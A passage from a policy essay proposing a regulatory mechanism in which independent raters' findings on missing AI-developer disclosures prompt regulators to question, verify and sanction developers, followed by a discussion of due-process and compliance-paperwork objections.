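2. **A published trigger.** The regulator commits to questioning a developer when two raters, working from separate evidence, find that the same required disclosure is missing or contradicted. A low total score triggers nothing.
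3. **A deadline.** The developer has 30 days to answer. It can keep trade secrets from the public but not from the regulator.
4. **Verification.** The regulator compares a sample of answers with internal records, or sends an auditor that it has chosen and paid.
5. **Sanctions.** The regulator can penalise a developer for ignoring the question, answering falsely or breaking the underlying duty.
6. **A public record.** The regulator publishes the question, the date of the answer and the outcome, including when the developer turns out to have been right.

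Suppose two raters notice that a developer has published no incident figures. The regulator writes to ask for them, and the developer replies that it found 12 incidents. A check of the developer's test records reveals five more that its staff had discussed in writing. The regulator can then fine the developer for a false answer, and raters can mark the claim as contradicted in the next edition of their ratings.

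The workload would be manageable. If raters checked ten disclosures at each of nine developers and found a fifth missing, the regulator would send 18 questions per edition. The narrow trigger keeps that number down. Requiring separate evidence prevents a mistake from counting twice when one rater copies another.

The EU could try this without a new law for any disclosure the AI Act already requires. Making developers publish incident totals would probably take new legislation, because the Act only requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. California would need to amend SB 53 to cover more incidents and to make asking questions a routine part of an official's job.

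### Due process and paperwork

Developers could fairly object that basing a legal demand on a private group's opinion would make that group a regulator without the safeguards that bind a public agency. Nobody elected the raters, and developers have no right to appeal a grade. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the issues it grades, and it keeps its panellists' individual grades confidential.

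Under this arrangement, raters could only prompt the regulator to ask a question, which any member of the public can already try to do through the EU's complaint tool. The regulator would make its own findings before penalising a developer, and the developer could challenge those findings in court. The regulator should accept findings only from raters that publish their evidence, disclose conflicts of interest and let developers reply before publication. The Transparency Index broadly meets these conditions, but the AI Safety Index would need to add a rebuttal stage.

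The objection is partly right, because answering official questions takes staff time and a hostile rater could try to prompt as many of them as possible. The regulator could publish how often each rater's findings proved correct and stop accepting findings from raters that were usually wrong.

Another objection is that the arrangement would reward paperwork. Large developers would hire compliance staff to produce perfect disclosures, and smaller developers with equally safe models would spend money on forms. Water utilities and heart surgeons found ways to improve their published results without improving what mattered, and AI developers, who are at least as resourceful, could do the same.

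A regulator can best deter well-written but misleading disclosures by checking them against developers' internal records. It should also check some disclosures at random, including those of developers with excellent scores. It should penalise developers for hiding incidents but never for the number they report, because otherwise they will stop looking for incidents. Requiring only a short list of disclosures would keep the burden on small companies fairly low.

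A developer could still describe a weak practice accurately, answer every question on time and face no penalty. The arrangement can establish whether a developer's claims are true, but legislators would have to decide separately how much safety to require and give the regulator authority to enforce that standard.
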